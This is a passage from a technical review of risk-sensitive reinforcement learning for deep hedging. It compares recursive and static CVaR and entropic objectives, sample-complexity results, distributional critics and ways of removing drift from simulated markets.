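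The equation exactly reproduces the original deep hedging objective only for the mean. CVaR does not match because it is not time-consistent. The entropic measure is time-consistent, but it does not scale in proportion to the size of a position, so discounting cash flows before applying it gives a different result from discounting afterwards. The original method discounts all cash flows to the start date, so the bank's risk aversion per unit of current money falls with the discount factor, while the new equation keeps it constant. Over thirty trading days at 4% interest, the two levels of risk aversion differ by only about 0.5%.

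### A critic for the entropic measure

Murray, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hedging: Continuous Reinforcement Learning for Hedging of General Portfolios across Multiple Risk Aversions*, test a recursive method for the entropic measure. Let Y be the next reward plus the value of the next state. The critic has to learn

V(s) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λY)]

One could minimise the squared difference between exp(−λV(s)) and exp(−λY), but the training is unstable. Large negative estimates make the exponentials enormous, and the program can often reduce the loss just by raising all its value estimates, whatever the rewards. Murray and colleagues instead minimise

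E[ (1/λ) exp(−λ(Y − V(s))) − V(s) ]

The derivative with respect to V(s) is E[exp(−λ(Y − V(s)))] − 1, which is zero exactly when V(s) is the entropic value. The program computes Y with a slowly changing copy of the critic to keep the target steady.

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative of the OCE objective b + E[u(Y − b)] for the exponential utility, with V(s) in place of b. For that utility, the best value of the cash variable b equals the OCE, so one network can serve as both the critic and b(s). *Deep Bellman Hedging* needs two networks because it allows other utilities.

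The policy and the critic also take λ as an input. Each training episode uses a λ drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 1, so one pair of networks covers the whole range.

The experiment uses 200,000 simulated thirty-day Heston price paths. On each path, the bank has sold a call on $100 of stock, with one of nine strike prices from 90% to 110% of the starting price. Trading costs are 0.2%. The networks' inputs include Greeks from the Black–Scholes model, which does not model random changes in volatility. The policy network learns a correction to the Black–Scholes hedge, and the critic learns a correction to the book value.

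To check the critic, Murray and colleagues drew 100 combinations of strike price and λ and ran the policy on 10,000 paths for each. The root-mean-square difference between the critic's values and the simulated scores was 0.014. For comparison, an option with a strike price equal to the stock price costs on the order of $1. At λ = 0.1, the policy matched networks trained separately for each strike with ordinary deep hedging, and it beat the Black–Scholes hedge every time.

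The policy leaves the option unhedged at very low λ and approaches a full hedge at high λ. When the researchers raised λ partway through an episode, the policy increased the hedge at once. When they lowered λ, it kept the existing position to avoid trading costs. The critic also priced options lasting 31 to 60 days, which were absent from the training data. Those prices rose with maturity and had the right shape across strike prices, but checking these patterns is a weaker test than comparing the prices with simulated scores.

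The experiment used only portfolios consisting of a single call, so it does not show that the method can handle the mixed portfolios it was designed for. The problem described earlier for short calls also applies in this market, where the true entropic score of a partly hedged call is minus infinity.

### More trades can mean more measured risk

Suppose a bank hedges at N trading dates over a fixed period, and each date leaves an independent error, a gain or a loss of σ/√N with equal probability. The total error has standard deviation σ for every N, so adding trading dates divides the same total risk into smaller pieces.

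At the 50% level, the CVaR of one error is −σ/√N, because the loss makes up the worse half of its outcomes. Recursive CVaR adds up these scores, by cash invariance, to

N × (−σ/√N) = −σ√N

This is the result of losing every toss. Static CVaR instead approaches −0.80σ, because the total approaches a normal distribution. The table uses σ = 1. Thirty errors could represent daily trading for thirty days, and 240 errors could represent hourly trading for eight hours a day over the same thirty days.

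| Number of errors | Static CVaR at 50% | Recursive CVaR at 50% | Entropic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| 30 | −0.79 | −5.48 | −0.50 |
| 240 | −0.80 | −15.49 | −0.50 |

With thirty errors, the recursive score corresponds to an outcome with a probability of about one in a billion. The score grows in the same way at other CVaR levels and for other error distributions. CVaR is proportional to the size of an error, so replacing one error with N errors, each √N times smaller, multiplies the recursive score by √N.

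Utilities without a kink at zero avoid this growth. Their penalty for a small error is proportional to its variance, σ²/N, so the sum over N errors stays bounded as N grows. Under the "Vicky" utility with λ = 1 and σ = 1, the recursive score is N(1 − √(1 + 1/N)), which approaches −0.5, the same limit as for the entropic measure, while the static score approaches about −0.35. As errors become smaller, recursive OCEs with the same curvature at zero approach the same entropic score. The utility's shape further from zero matters only if single errors can be large, for example because prices jump.

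Recursive CVaR can even penalise risk that frequent trading removes. In the Black–Scholes model without trading costs, the standard hedge with N trading steps has an error of order 1/N at each step, and the total error vanishes as N grows. But recursive CVaR adds a penalty of order 1/N at each step, and the sum of these N penalties does not vanish.

An α that suits a daily model therefore means something different in an hourly one. Buehler and colleagues also note that solving their equation with steps of several days generally gives a different value function unless the objective is the mean. A bank could mix CVaR with the mean at every step and weight CVaR in proportion to 1/√N, which would keep the total penalty stable in the example, but it would have to adjust the weight whenever it changed its trading frequency.

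### Choosing between the objectives

The static objective is easier to interpret because it describes the distribution of the final profit and loss. Cherrat and colleagues use it for hedging and point out that banks report regulatory capital as CVaR at prescribed levels. A recursive CVaR of −15 cannot be read as the average of any particular fraction of final results. If a bank wants a good static score, optimising the recursive objective can also lower that score, as in the two-state environment.

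The recursive objective is attractive when the agent must stay cautious wherever it ends up, whereas a static CVaR policy may stop hedging after a large enough loss. Mortensen and Talebi similarly note that in safety-critical systems, a static objective may let an agent enter high-risk states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory remains acceptable. They add that controlling risk at every step can be desirable or too conservative, depending on the application, and treat the two objectives as separate modelling choices.

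For a single option with a fixed maturity, the static objective is usually the better match, and having to keep track of the profit and loss is only a small drawback. A recursive objective is better suited to a derivatives book that never closes, because the book has no natural final date at which to measure a total. Banks that can accept the entropic measure's severe treatment of large losses can use it and avoid having to choose between the two.

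### Measuring the risk of single rewards

In 2023, Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli introduced a different per-step objective that ignores the order of rewards. It applies the OCE to the reward at a randomly chosen step of the episode, with earlier steps more likely if later rewards are discounted. As described earlier, each reward r then becomes b + u(r − b) for a fixed cash variable b. Unlike in the recursive form, the same b applies in every state and at every step. Lee and colleagues extended this objective to problems with constraints.

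This objective counts uneven rewards as risky even when they are certain. For example, one stream has certain rewards of 1 and 1, and another has certain rewards of 0 and 2. Without discounting, static and recursive CVaR score both streams 2. The reward-based CVaR at the 50% level scores the first stream 2 and the second 0, because the worse half of the second stream's rewards is 0.

Constraints work the same way. A designer might require the average of a robot's fastest 10% of speeds to stay below a limit. Each constraint has its own cash variable and a multiplier that sets how heavily breaking the constraint is penalised. With these numbers fixed, the adjusted rewards and penalties combine into one ordinary reward, and PPO can train a policy on it. The outer loop that updates the cash variables also raises the multiplier of any constraint the policy broke.

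For fixed cash variables, Lee and colleagues prove that this use of multipliers leaves the optimal value unchanged if some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. To extend the result to the original problem, they assume that such a policy exists for all cash variables in a range around the best ones. That range isn't known in advance, so the program may search outside it. The convergence proof also needs bounded rewards, a smooth objective and a nearly optimal policy in every round. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of rounds grows like 1/ε⁸, so halving the tolerance ε can require 256 times as many rounds.

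The experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and add random noise to the robot's actions. The objective is the expected reward, and only the constraint uses CVaR. The table shows averages over the last ten evaluation episodes of the navigation tasks. The cost is the number of steps on which the robot broke a safety rule.

| Task | Cost, plain PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, plain PPO | Reward, constrained |
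|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained robots broke no rules, but they earned almost 90% less reward on the Button task. The plain PPO robots had no constraint, so the table does not separate the effect of constraining CVaR from that of constraining average cost. According to Lee and colleagues, none of the constrained PPO methods in the benchmark's published results reached zero violations. In separate tasks with a speed limit, the cash variable settled at the matching quantile of the robot's speeds, as expected from the theory.

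### How much data does the recursive objective need?

This example, which is not from the papers, shows why learning a recursive objective can be hard. An agent starts in danger. At each of nineteen steps, it stays in danger with probability 10% and otherwise reaches safety, which gives a reward of 1 at the end. If it is still in danger after all nineteen steps, it chooses between two actions without knowing which gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0.

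Only one episode in 10¹⁹ reaches that choice. The wrong action lowers the static CVaR at the 10% level from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, but it lowers the recursive CVaR from 1 to 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes at every step are exactly those in which the agent remains in danger. To maximise the recursive objective, the agent has to learn about a situation it will almost certainly never see.

#### Learning by trial and error

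Xu and colleagues analyse an agent that learns over K episodes of H steps. They assume finite numbers of states (S) and actions (A), known rewards between 0 and 1, and unknown transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OCE-VI, estimates these probabilities from past visits and solves the recursive Bellman equation with a bonus for rarely tried actions. At step h, the bonus is proportional to |u(−(H − h))|, so a more risk-averse agent explores more.

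Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all K episodes. For CVaR, their upper bound grows roughly like

S × √(A × K) × α^(−H/2)

For twenty-one steps at the 10% level, the last factor is about 3 × 10¹⁰. It comes from the weights that the imaginary opponent can apply at every step. The lower bound has no exponential factor and grows only like H√(SAHK/α).

Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to a step in their proof, but the danger example suggests that some exponential growth is unavoidable for CVaR, because no algorithm can do better than guess until an episode reaches the final choice. The static objective avoids this problem. The bound for its optimistic algorithm, described earlier, has a factor of 1/α but does not grow exponentially with the number of steps. The recursive objective is therefore not easier to learn, even though its Bellman equation is easier to work with.

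#### Learning from a simulator

The final choice is easy to study with a simulator that can start in any state. Mortensen and Talebi assume such a simulator, finitely many states and actions, and known rewards between 0 and 1. Their problems continue indefinitely with discount factor γ. They multiply the OCE by γ, whereas *Deep Bellman Hedging* applies the discount factor inside the OCE. This difference doesn't matter for CVaR, but it does for the entropic measure.

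Their method samples every combination of state and action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the Bellman equation with those estimates. Let L = 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the effective number of steps. Up to constants and logarithms, a policy within ε of the best value needs at most SA/ε² times the following factor:

| Measure | Factor |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | L⁶/α² |
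| Mean minus half the variance | L⁸ |
| Entropic | L⁵(exp(λL) − 1)²/λ |
| Worst possible outcome | No finite number is enough |

The CVaR bound has no exponential term because the simulator can sample rare states directly. Its dependence on α matches the lower bound that Mortensen and Talebi prove, which grows like L²/α². An earlier analysis designed only for CVaR needs just L⁴/α² samples, so their general method is not the most sample-efficient for CVaR.

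The last row illustrates an impossibility result. If the utility is minus infinity for some losses, no number of samples is enough in general, except for utilities whose OCE is the mean. Suppose an action succeeds either always or in all but one in a million attempts. The worst outcome is success in the first case and failure in the second, but about 2.3 million samples are too few for an algorithm to tell the two cases apart with an error probability of 5%. The number of samples needed grows without limit as failure becomes rarer. The same argument applies to the static objective.

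#### Learning from a fixed dataset

In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) study both objectives when the agent cannot collect new data. They assume K recorded episodes with rewards between 0 and 1. A coverage coefficient C* measures how much more often the best policy visits any state and action than the policy that generated the data did. They also assume that the slope of the utility is at most M over the relevant range, where M is 1/α for CVaR.

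Their algorithms are deliberately pessimistic and subtract a penalty from the estimated value of any action that is rare in the data. The static version uses the augmented state and a grid of starting budgets. For both objectives, the stated bound on the shortfall grows at most like

H² × M × √(C* × S / K)

up to logarithms, and the static version has an additional error of (1 + M) times the grid spacing. Both objectives also have the same form of lower bound, which falls like 1/√K.

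The upper bound for the recursive objective cannot be correct as stated. In the danger example, a dataset that tries both actions equally often has C* = 2. Without its constants and logarithms, the paper's more detailed bound for CVaR at the 10% level falls below 0.01 after about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes. That many episodes would almost certainly include no visit to the final choice, so the algorithm would still have to guess, and a wrong guess loses 1.

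The problem arises where the proof sketch averages estimation errors over the states that the best policy visits. This average uses the ordinary probabilities, but recursive CVaR gives the bad states up to 1/α times more weight at every step. The coverage coefficient would have to use the reweighted probabilities, or the bound would need an extra factor like the one in Xu and colleagues' result.

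Wang, Lyu and colleagues also extend both algorithms to large state spaces in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The bounds then depend on d instead of the number of states. The recursive version averages errors in the same way and has the same problem. The static bounds avoid this problem because, once the budget is part of the state, the algorithm maximises an ordinary expected value.

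## Can one trained model serve several risk preferences?

A single trained model can score a given policy under many risk preferences, but finding the best policy for a new preference usually takes further optimisation. Deep hedging fixes the utility function u before training, so a bank that changes u has to retrain the model. Cherrat and colleagues point out that a trading desk rarely works with only one preference. It reports capital as CVaR at prescribed levels, sets internal limits that combine several levels, and revises its risk aversion over time.

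A network that takes λ as an input covers the whole entropic family but no other risk preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) uses a similar idea because earlier distributional methods learned a policy for only one risk measure at a time. Cherrat and colleagues instead train a network on the whole distribution of the return and apply the preference afterwards.

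### Learning a distribution through its quantiles

The τ-quantile of a return is the value that the return falls below with probability τ. A distributional critic is a network that takes a state and outputs M quantiles of the rewards still to come, at evenly spaced levels. It learns them from simulated episodes by minimising the quantile loss, which multiplies the size of the error by τ when the prediction is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. For the 10% quantile, the loss weights overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates, and its average is smallest when 10% of returns lie below the prediction.

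This loss does not involve u. Each of the M quantiles z_1, …, z_M represents an equal share of the probability, so a program can approximate any OCE by a search over one number:

OCE ≈ max over b of { b + (1/M) Σ u(z_i − b) }

For example, the earlier gamble pays 10 with probability 0.8, 0 with probability 0.1 and −20 with probability 0.1. Its ten quantiles at 5%, 15%, …, 95% are −20, 0 and eight 10s. These ten numbers are enough to compute the mean (6), CVaR at 20% (−10), the entropic measure at λ = 0.1 (−1.25) and the "Vicky" OCE (3.6).

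A network cannot learn CVaR as directly as it learns a quantile, because no loss function has CVaR alone as its minimiser. It can learn CVaR together with the matching quantile, but only at a level fixed in advance.

### Preferences as weights on quantiles

Cherrat and colleagues describe a preference by a weight w(τ) on each quantile Z_τ of the return:

score = ∫ w(τ) Z_τ dτ, where the weights average 1

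Weighting all quantiles equally gives the mean. CVaR at level α puts weight 1/α on the quantiles below α and zero on the others. If the weights are non-negative and never increase with the quantile level τ, the score is a coherent risk measure and equals a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

This family overlaps with the OCEs, but neither contains the other. For example, the average of CVaR at 1% and CVaR at 10% puts weight 55 on the worst 1% of outcomes and 5 on the next 9%. It is not an OCE, because it needs two cash variables, one for each level. Every weighted score doubles when the position doubles, and the only OCEs with that property are the mean, CVaR and mixtures of the two, so no other OCE is a weighted score.

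The entropic measure is an OCE but has no fixed quantile weights. A program can still compute it from the same quantiles, as in the example above. Its gradient weights each quantile by exp(−λz_i), which depends on the outcome's size rather than its rank.

#### When small errors matter

A learned distribution is never exact, but if no weight exceeds K, the error in the score is at most K times the average gap between the learned and true quantiles. The same bound holds for an OCE whose utility has a slope of at most K.

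Without such a limit, a tiny error in the distribution can cause a large error in the score. For example, the weights w(τ) = 1/(2√τ) grow without bound near the worst outcome and put a total weight of √ε on the worst fraction ε of outcomes. If the critic underestimates the loss by 100 in the worst one in 10,000 cases, the average quantile gap is only 0.01, but the score is wrong by 1. If it underestimates the loss by 1,000 in the worst one in a million cases, the gap is 0.001 and the score is still wrong by 1. The Wang transform, a risk measure from insurance, also has unbounded weights, and the exponential utility has an unbounded slope.

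To test how well a critic's quantiles reproduce scores, Cherrat and colleagues fitted three 64-quantile critics to the results of a near-optimal entropic hedge. They then compared the critics' scores under nine risk preferences with simulated values. Errors were 0.6 to 3.8% for preferences close to the mean, about 12% for CVaR at 1%, and 20 to 21% for the entropic measure at λ = 50. All nine scores were too favourable, so a bank that relied on them would set aside too little capital.

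The coarse quantiles probably explain part of this bias. The lowest of 64 evenly spaced quantiles is at the 0.8% level, and the critic uses that quantile as its estimate of CVaR at 1%. For a normal distribution with mean zero, this alone makes the estimate about 9% too favourable.

If a bank only wants to score one policy from the start date, it can simulate the policy, store the returns and compute any OCE from them. The critic is more useful partway through an episode, because it gives a distribution for every state without a new simulation.

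### Why a new preference needs a new policy

Cherrat and colleagues still trained a separate hedging policy for each risk preference in the call-option tests described earlier. Their three simulated markets (Black–Scholes, Heston and one with sudden jumps) have the same overall variance. Each policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained on 4,096 new simulated paths per training step.

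With ten trading dates and a cost of 1%, the pathwise policies came within 2% of the dynamic-programming references, as reported earlier. The references are approximate, and in the Heston market the learned CVaR hedges scored slightly above them. With thirty trading dates, the gap was at most 2.8% wherever a reference existed.

The next table shows how a hedge trained for one risk preference scores under another. The results are for the Black–Scholes market after 512 training steps, as percentages of the initial stock price. "Two-level" is the average of CVaR at 1% and 10%.

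| Trained for | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 10% | Two-level | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 50% | −4.22 | −7.46 | −9.34 | −5.30 |
| CVaR at 10% | −4.57 | −5.25 | −5.70 | −4.73 |
| Two-level | −4.64 | −5.31 | −5.64 | −4.75 |
| Wang | −4.45 | −5.35 | −5.84 | −4.66 |

In all three markets, the hedge trained for a given preference was the best one under that preference. How much a bank loses by keeping an old hedge varies widely. A bank that moves from CVaR at 50% to CVaR at 10% without retraining gets −7.46 instead of −5.25. If it moves from CVaR at 10% to the two-level mixture, it loses only 0.06.

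The hedges also differ in how often they trade. In the dynamic-programming solutions for the same market, the hedge for CVaR at 50% averages 4.55 trades per path, and the hedge for CVaR at 10% averages 7.12. Under the entropic measure, the average rises from 1.83 trades at λ = 10 to 4.65 at λ = 50.

### Why choosing greedily in each state fails

Applying the new preference to the learned distribution in each state is not a substitute for retraining because, as described earlier, this greedy rule does not maximise the risk measure of the total reward. Moghimi and Ku add in *Beyond CVaR* (2025), citing Lim and Malik, that the resulting policy is not optimal for the recursive objective either. According to *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025), the rule can also make value estimates too optimistic or too conservative.

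A small example, not taken from these papers, shows how this happens. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure 0.8 and two successive coin tosses, each paying 2 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent's risk preference is CVaR at 50%.

| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 1 | Static CVaR | Recursive CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss | Toss | 1.25 | 0 |
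| Sure 0.8 | Sure 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss | Sure 0.8 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Sure 0.8 | Toss | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two tosses together have a CVaR of 1, more than the sure 0.8, so a greedy agent tosses after either first reward. This gives a static score of 1.25 and a recursive score of 0, below the best possible scores of 1.35 and 0.8. The agent falls short on the static objective because it ignores how the tosses combine with the first reward, and on the recursive objective because it measures the risk of both tosses together instead of after each toss.

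Telling the agent its first reward does not help as long as the agent compares CVaRs. The reward adds the same amount to both options, and CVaR is cash-invariant, so both CVaRs shift by that amount and their ranking stays the same.

### Planning with one critic

Cherrat and colleagues also tested a method that applies a new preference at the moment of trading. It uses a critic trained on a simple hedge, the Black–Scholes delta rounded to the nearest tenth of a share. On each date, the planner works as follows:

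```
for each allowed holding:
    for each of 31 possible prices on the next date:
        get the critic's quantiles for the rest of the episode
    combine them with the profit and loss so far
    compute the score under the chosen preference
trade to the holding with the best score
```

For CVaR, the score is the expected utility with b fixed in advance, so the planner avoids the greedy rule's mistake. The planner assumes the bank will return to the simple hedge after the next trade. If the critic is exact and b is the best value for the simple hedge, the planned hedge's CVaR is at least as high as the simple hedge's. A similar guarantee holds for the entropic measure, which needs no b.

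The test used ten trading dates, a lot size of 0.1 shares, a cost of 0.2% and a fixed fee per trade. The table gives the results for the entropic measure as percentages of the initial stock price.

| | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 25 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hedge | −3.03 | −3.05 | −3.08 | −3.15 |
| Planned hedge | −2.59 | −2.73 | −2.84 | −2.96 |
| Dynamic programming | −2.57 | −2.67 | −2.78 | −2.91 |
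| Share of the gap that planning closed | 95% | 84% | 81% | 79% |

The planned hedge made 0.5 to 2.4 trades per path, compared with 7.0 for the simple hedge. Planning works well even though the critic's scores can be inaccurate, because it only uses them to rank the possible holdings. Under the entropic measure, an error that shifts every holding's score by the same amount does not change the ranking.

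For CVaR at the 10% level, the planner closed 86% of the gap after three passes, with b updated after each pass to match the planned hedge. At the 50% level, it closed 28% after three passes and only 3% after eight. Once b changes, a higher CVaR is no longer guaranteed, because the critic still describes the simple hedge.

Planning also needs a model of the next price move when trading, and about 400 evaluations of the critic per decision with thirteen possible holdings. Cherrat and colleagues did not compare the planner with separately trained policies on the same problem, so it is unknown how much performance is lost by not retraining. They also tried training a policy on the critic's derivative with respect to the action, but this policy closed only 52 to 67% of the gap in two markets and failed in others.

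### One agent for every CVaR level

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires and colleagues identify when choosing greedily from a distribution leads to an optimal policy. Their method works backwards like ordinary dynamic programming but stores a whole return distribution for each state. The state includes the "stock", a starting value plus the rewards collected so far. Without discounting, a stock that starts at −b always equals minus the remaining budget.

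For episodes of limited length without discounting, the method works exactly when the objective is "indifferent to mixtures". This means that if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another in every state, it also scores at least as well when the state is random. CVaR violates this condition in the coin-toss example. Tossing has the higher CVaR after each first reward, but tossing every time is worse overall than tossing only after a reward of 0.

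Every expected utility meets the condition, so the method can optimise any OCE if a program also searches over b. In the coin-toss example, the best b is 1.8. After a first reward of 0, the tosses fall short of the remaining budget by 0.45 on average, and the sure amount falls short by 1. After a first reward of 1, the tosses fall short by 0.2 on average, and the sure amount does not fall short. The optimal policy chooses the smaller average shortfall each time, so it takes the tosses after a reward of 0 and the sure amount after a reward of 1.

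When episodes have no fixed end and later rewards are discounted, the guarantees also require two properties. Discounting two returns equally must never reverse their ranking, and the score must change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the return distribution. The utility for CVaR meets both requirements, but the exponential utility does not.

CVaR is a special case in which one policy can serve many preferences. For a fixed b, the level α only multiplies the expected shortfall by 1/α, which does not change the best action. A policy trained for every starting budget b therefore covers every level, and only the choice of b depends on α. The table shows this for the two-state environment from earlier sections. Each entry in the last four columns is b minus 1/α times the smallest expected shortfall, and the largest entry in a column is the best possible CVaR at that level.

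| Starting budget b | Smallest expected shortfall | α = 10% | α = 25% | α = 50% | α = 100% (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 1.5 | 0.1875 | −0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.3125 |
| 2.5 | 0.875 | −6.25 | −1 | 0.75 | 1.625 |

An error of ε in the expected shortfall becomes an error of ε/α in CVaR, so a smaller α requires a more accurate policy. Ávila Pires and colleagues state an error bound of 4ε for CVaR, which omits the factor 1/α.

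A utility with a different shape generally needs a new policy, but existing policies can provide a starting point. Given the return distributions of several policies, the agent can follow whichever policy has the highest expected value of the new utility for the current state and stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that the combined policy is at least as good for that utility as each of the originals, but they do not test this experimentally.

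#### Gridworlds and Pong

The paper's agent, DηN, adds the stock as an input to QR-DQN, an existing algorithm that learns quantiles of the return. It chooses the action with the highest average utility over the predicted quantiles and trains on many starting stocks.

In one test on a four-by-four grid, the agent could collect a safe reward of 1 or head for a reward of 3 surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained the agent 30 times and ran each trained agent at several CVaR levels, changing only the starting stock. The agents took the safe reward at low levels and chose the risky one more often as the level rose. Some episodes ended with a return of zero, a poor result at any level. Errors in the predicted quantiles could make all actions look equally good, and the agent then moved at random.

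In the video game Pong, the agent's goal was to reach a chosen score rather than the highest one. Its utility was the negative of the distance between its score and the target, so it lost utility by scoring too much as well as too little. This tests whether one agent can pursue many targets, but not whether it is risk-averse. The table shows averages over 12 training runs, with points discounted over episodes of 25 seconds.

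| Target | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result | 2.26 | 1.90 | 0.88 | −0.23 | −1.03 | −2.06 | −3.97 |

The agent came close to every target except 4, perhaps because the training data contained too few high scores. Ávila Pires and colleagues could not reproduce these results without "stock editing", in which the program replaces the stock in recorded episodes with other values and recalculates it after each reward. The edited episodes are valid training data because the stock does not affect how the game responds to an action. The same editing works in a hedging simulator if the bank's past profit and loss does not affect market prices.

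## What happens when the training market is wrong?

Training on an OCE makes a policy cautious about the bad outcomes in its training paths, but those paths may be wrong. If simulated prices tend to rise, a network can improve its score by speculating instead of hedging. If real prices move slightly differently from simulated ones, a hedge that fits the simulation closely can lose far more than expected from its score. Market relationships, such as that between share prices and volatility, can also change after training.

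### When hedging turns into speculation

A simulator fitted to past prices reproduces past trends. Buehler and colleagues note in *Learning to Remove the Drift under Trading Frictions* (2021) that the S&P 500 had risen over the previous ten years. Owning shares and selling put options, which pay the buyer when prices fall, therefore appears profitable when a program is trained on that period.

The trend, or drift, is also very hard to estimate. With annual volatility of 20%, the average annual return over ten years has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a trend of 7% a year from no trend.

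Suppose the stock price changes once, by a normally distributed amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and trading is free. If h shares are the best hedge without a trend, the best holding under the entropic measure is

h + μ/(λσ²)

The second term does not depend on the option the bank has sold. For a stock at 100 with a trend of 7% a year, volatility of 20% and λ = 0.05, it is 0.35 shares, while hedging a call with a strike price of 100 takes about half a share. On its own, this position scores μ²/(2λσ²) if the trend is real. It scores minus that amount if there is no trend, and minus three times that amount if the trend has the opposite sign.

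### Removing the trend

Buehler and colleagues remove the trend by changing the probabilities of the simulated paths. They first train a network to trade when it holds no option that needs hedging. Training maximises b + E[u(G − b)], where G is the network's trading profit. Not trading scores zero, so a positive score means that the simulator contains profits that a network trained to hedge could also learn to exploit.

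At the optimum, a small change in b or in any holding has no effect on the score. Let q = u′(G − b) be the marginal utility on each path. The condition for b is E[q] = 1, so multiplying the probability of each path by q gives a valid new distribution. One more share on date k adds S_{k+1} − S_k to the profit, so the condition for the holdings is

E[ q × (S_{k+1} − S_k) | information on date k ] = 0

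The expected price change is therefore zero on every date under the new probabilities. The program keeps its simulated paths, weights each by q and trains the hedging network on the weighted average.

A simple case is the earlier one-step bet, which pays 2 or −1 with equal probability. At the best position, the marginal utilities are 2/3 and 4/3. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives new probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which lower the mean payment from 0.5 to zero.

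These weights are the worst-case weights of the dual representation. Among all reweightings that remove the trend, they are the closest to the original probabilities in the divergence associated with the utility function. With exponential utility and normally distributed returns, the variances and correlations do not change. CVaR is a poor choice for this step because it would give zero weight to every path that ends above b, which would remove those paths from the training set.

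For exponential utility and free trading, the original hedge splits exactly into a hedge and a speculation. Let G₀ be the profit of the best speculative strategy, G the profit of any further trades, Z the option's payout and Q the new distribution. Then

E[exp(−λ(G₀ + G − Z))] = E[exp(−λG₀)] × E_Q[exp(−λ(G − Z))]

The first factor on the right is fixed, so the best further trades are those that best hedge the option under Q. A network trained on the original paths would add the speculative strategy to this hedge.

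#### With trading costs

A bank cannot profit from a trend that is smaller than the cost of trading, so the new probabilities only have to bring an instrument's expected final value between its selling and buying prices. At a cost of 0.1% and a price of 100, that range is 99.9 to 100.1. The program subtracts trading costs from G, at the rate for very small trades, and then finds the weights as before. Small trends remain, and a network that later trains with lower costs could exploit them.

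Buehler and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated thirty-day paths of index and option prices, using a model fitted to the EURO STOXX 50. After reweighting, the expected payouts of calls and puts differed from their prices by no more than the trading costs. A new network trained to find profits in the reweighted market made gains close to zero. However, the researchers doubled the trading cost to 0.2% for this check, which made profits harder to find.

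In a second simulator, they hedged an option with a fixed payout, once with the original probabilities and once with the new ones. They then shifted the path probabilities in a direction that hurt the first hedge. Even a small shift made its results much worse but hardly changed those of the second hedge. Because the shifts targeted the first hedge, the comparison favours the second, but it still shows how much the first relied on the trend.

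### Does more risk aversion prevent speculation?

In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) kept the trend in the simulator and varied the level of CVaR. They subtracted the delta hedge from the network's holdings and examined the remaining strategy. They called it a statistical arbitrage if it needed no initial money and scored better than doing nothing.

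Their simulator has changing volatility, with parameters estimated from the S&P 500 between 2016 and 2020. Its trend is about 0.06% a day, or 15% a year. The bank sells a 63-day call with a strike of 100 on a stock at 100, for a premium of 3.16. Trading is free, and the bank can borrow up to 100. The table gives results on 100,000 test paths. CVaR levels follow the convention used here, so 5% means the worst 5% of outcomes.

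| CVaR level | Network's gain in CVaR over delta hedge | CVaR of the difference | Mean profit of the difference | Rank correlation between network and delta holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 80% | 1.26 | 0.81 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.79 | −0.07 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 15% | 0.13 | −1.21 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 0.12 | −2.12 | −0.37 | 0.97 |

At CVaR levels of 50% and above, the networks largely stopped hedging. Their mean extra profit was the same at each of these levels, probably because they bought as much stock as the borrowing limit allowed. At 15% and below, their holdings closely followed the delta hedge but carried slightly less risk. *Deep Hedging* also used CVaR at 50% and obtained a sensible hedge, but its simulated prices had no trend.

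At the 50% level, the difference does not quite meet the definition of statistical arbitrage, although it is plainly speculative. François and colleagues therefore suspect that removing statistical arbitrage from a simulator may not be enough to prevent speculation. This concern does not apply to the method above when trading is free, because Buehler and colleagues count any strategy with positive expected profit as statistical arbitrage, and their reweighting removes all such strategies.

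*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) repeats the test for networks that use a call option as a hedging instrument and finds no statistical arbitrage.

Choosing a low CVaR level is simpler than reweighting, but it makes the bank's risk aversion depend on a fault in its simulator. A bank that prefers a level of 50% can keep that level if it first removes the trend.

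### Planning for a worse distribution

Removing the trend leaves other errors in place, such as wrong volatility or missing crashes. Bartl, Drapeau and Tangpi (2017), in *Computational aspects of robust optimized certainty equivalents and option pricing*, study an OCE that allows for such errors by assuming the worst distribution near the expected one:

robust OCE(X) = sup over b of { b + inf over P of E_P[u(X − b)] }

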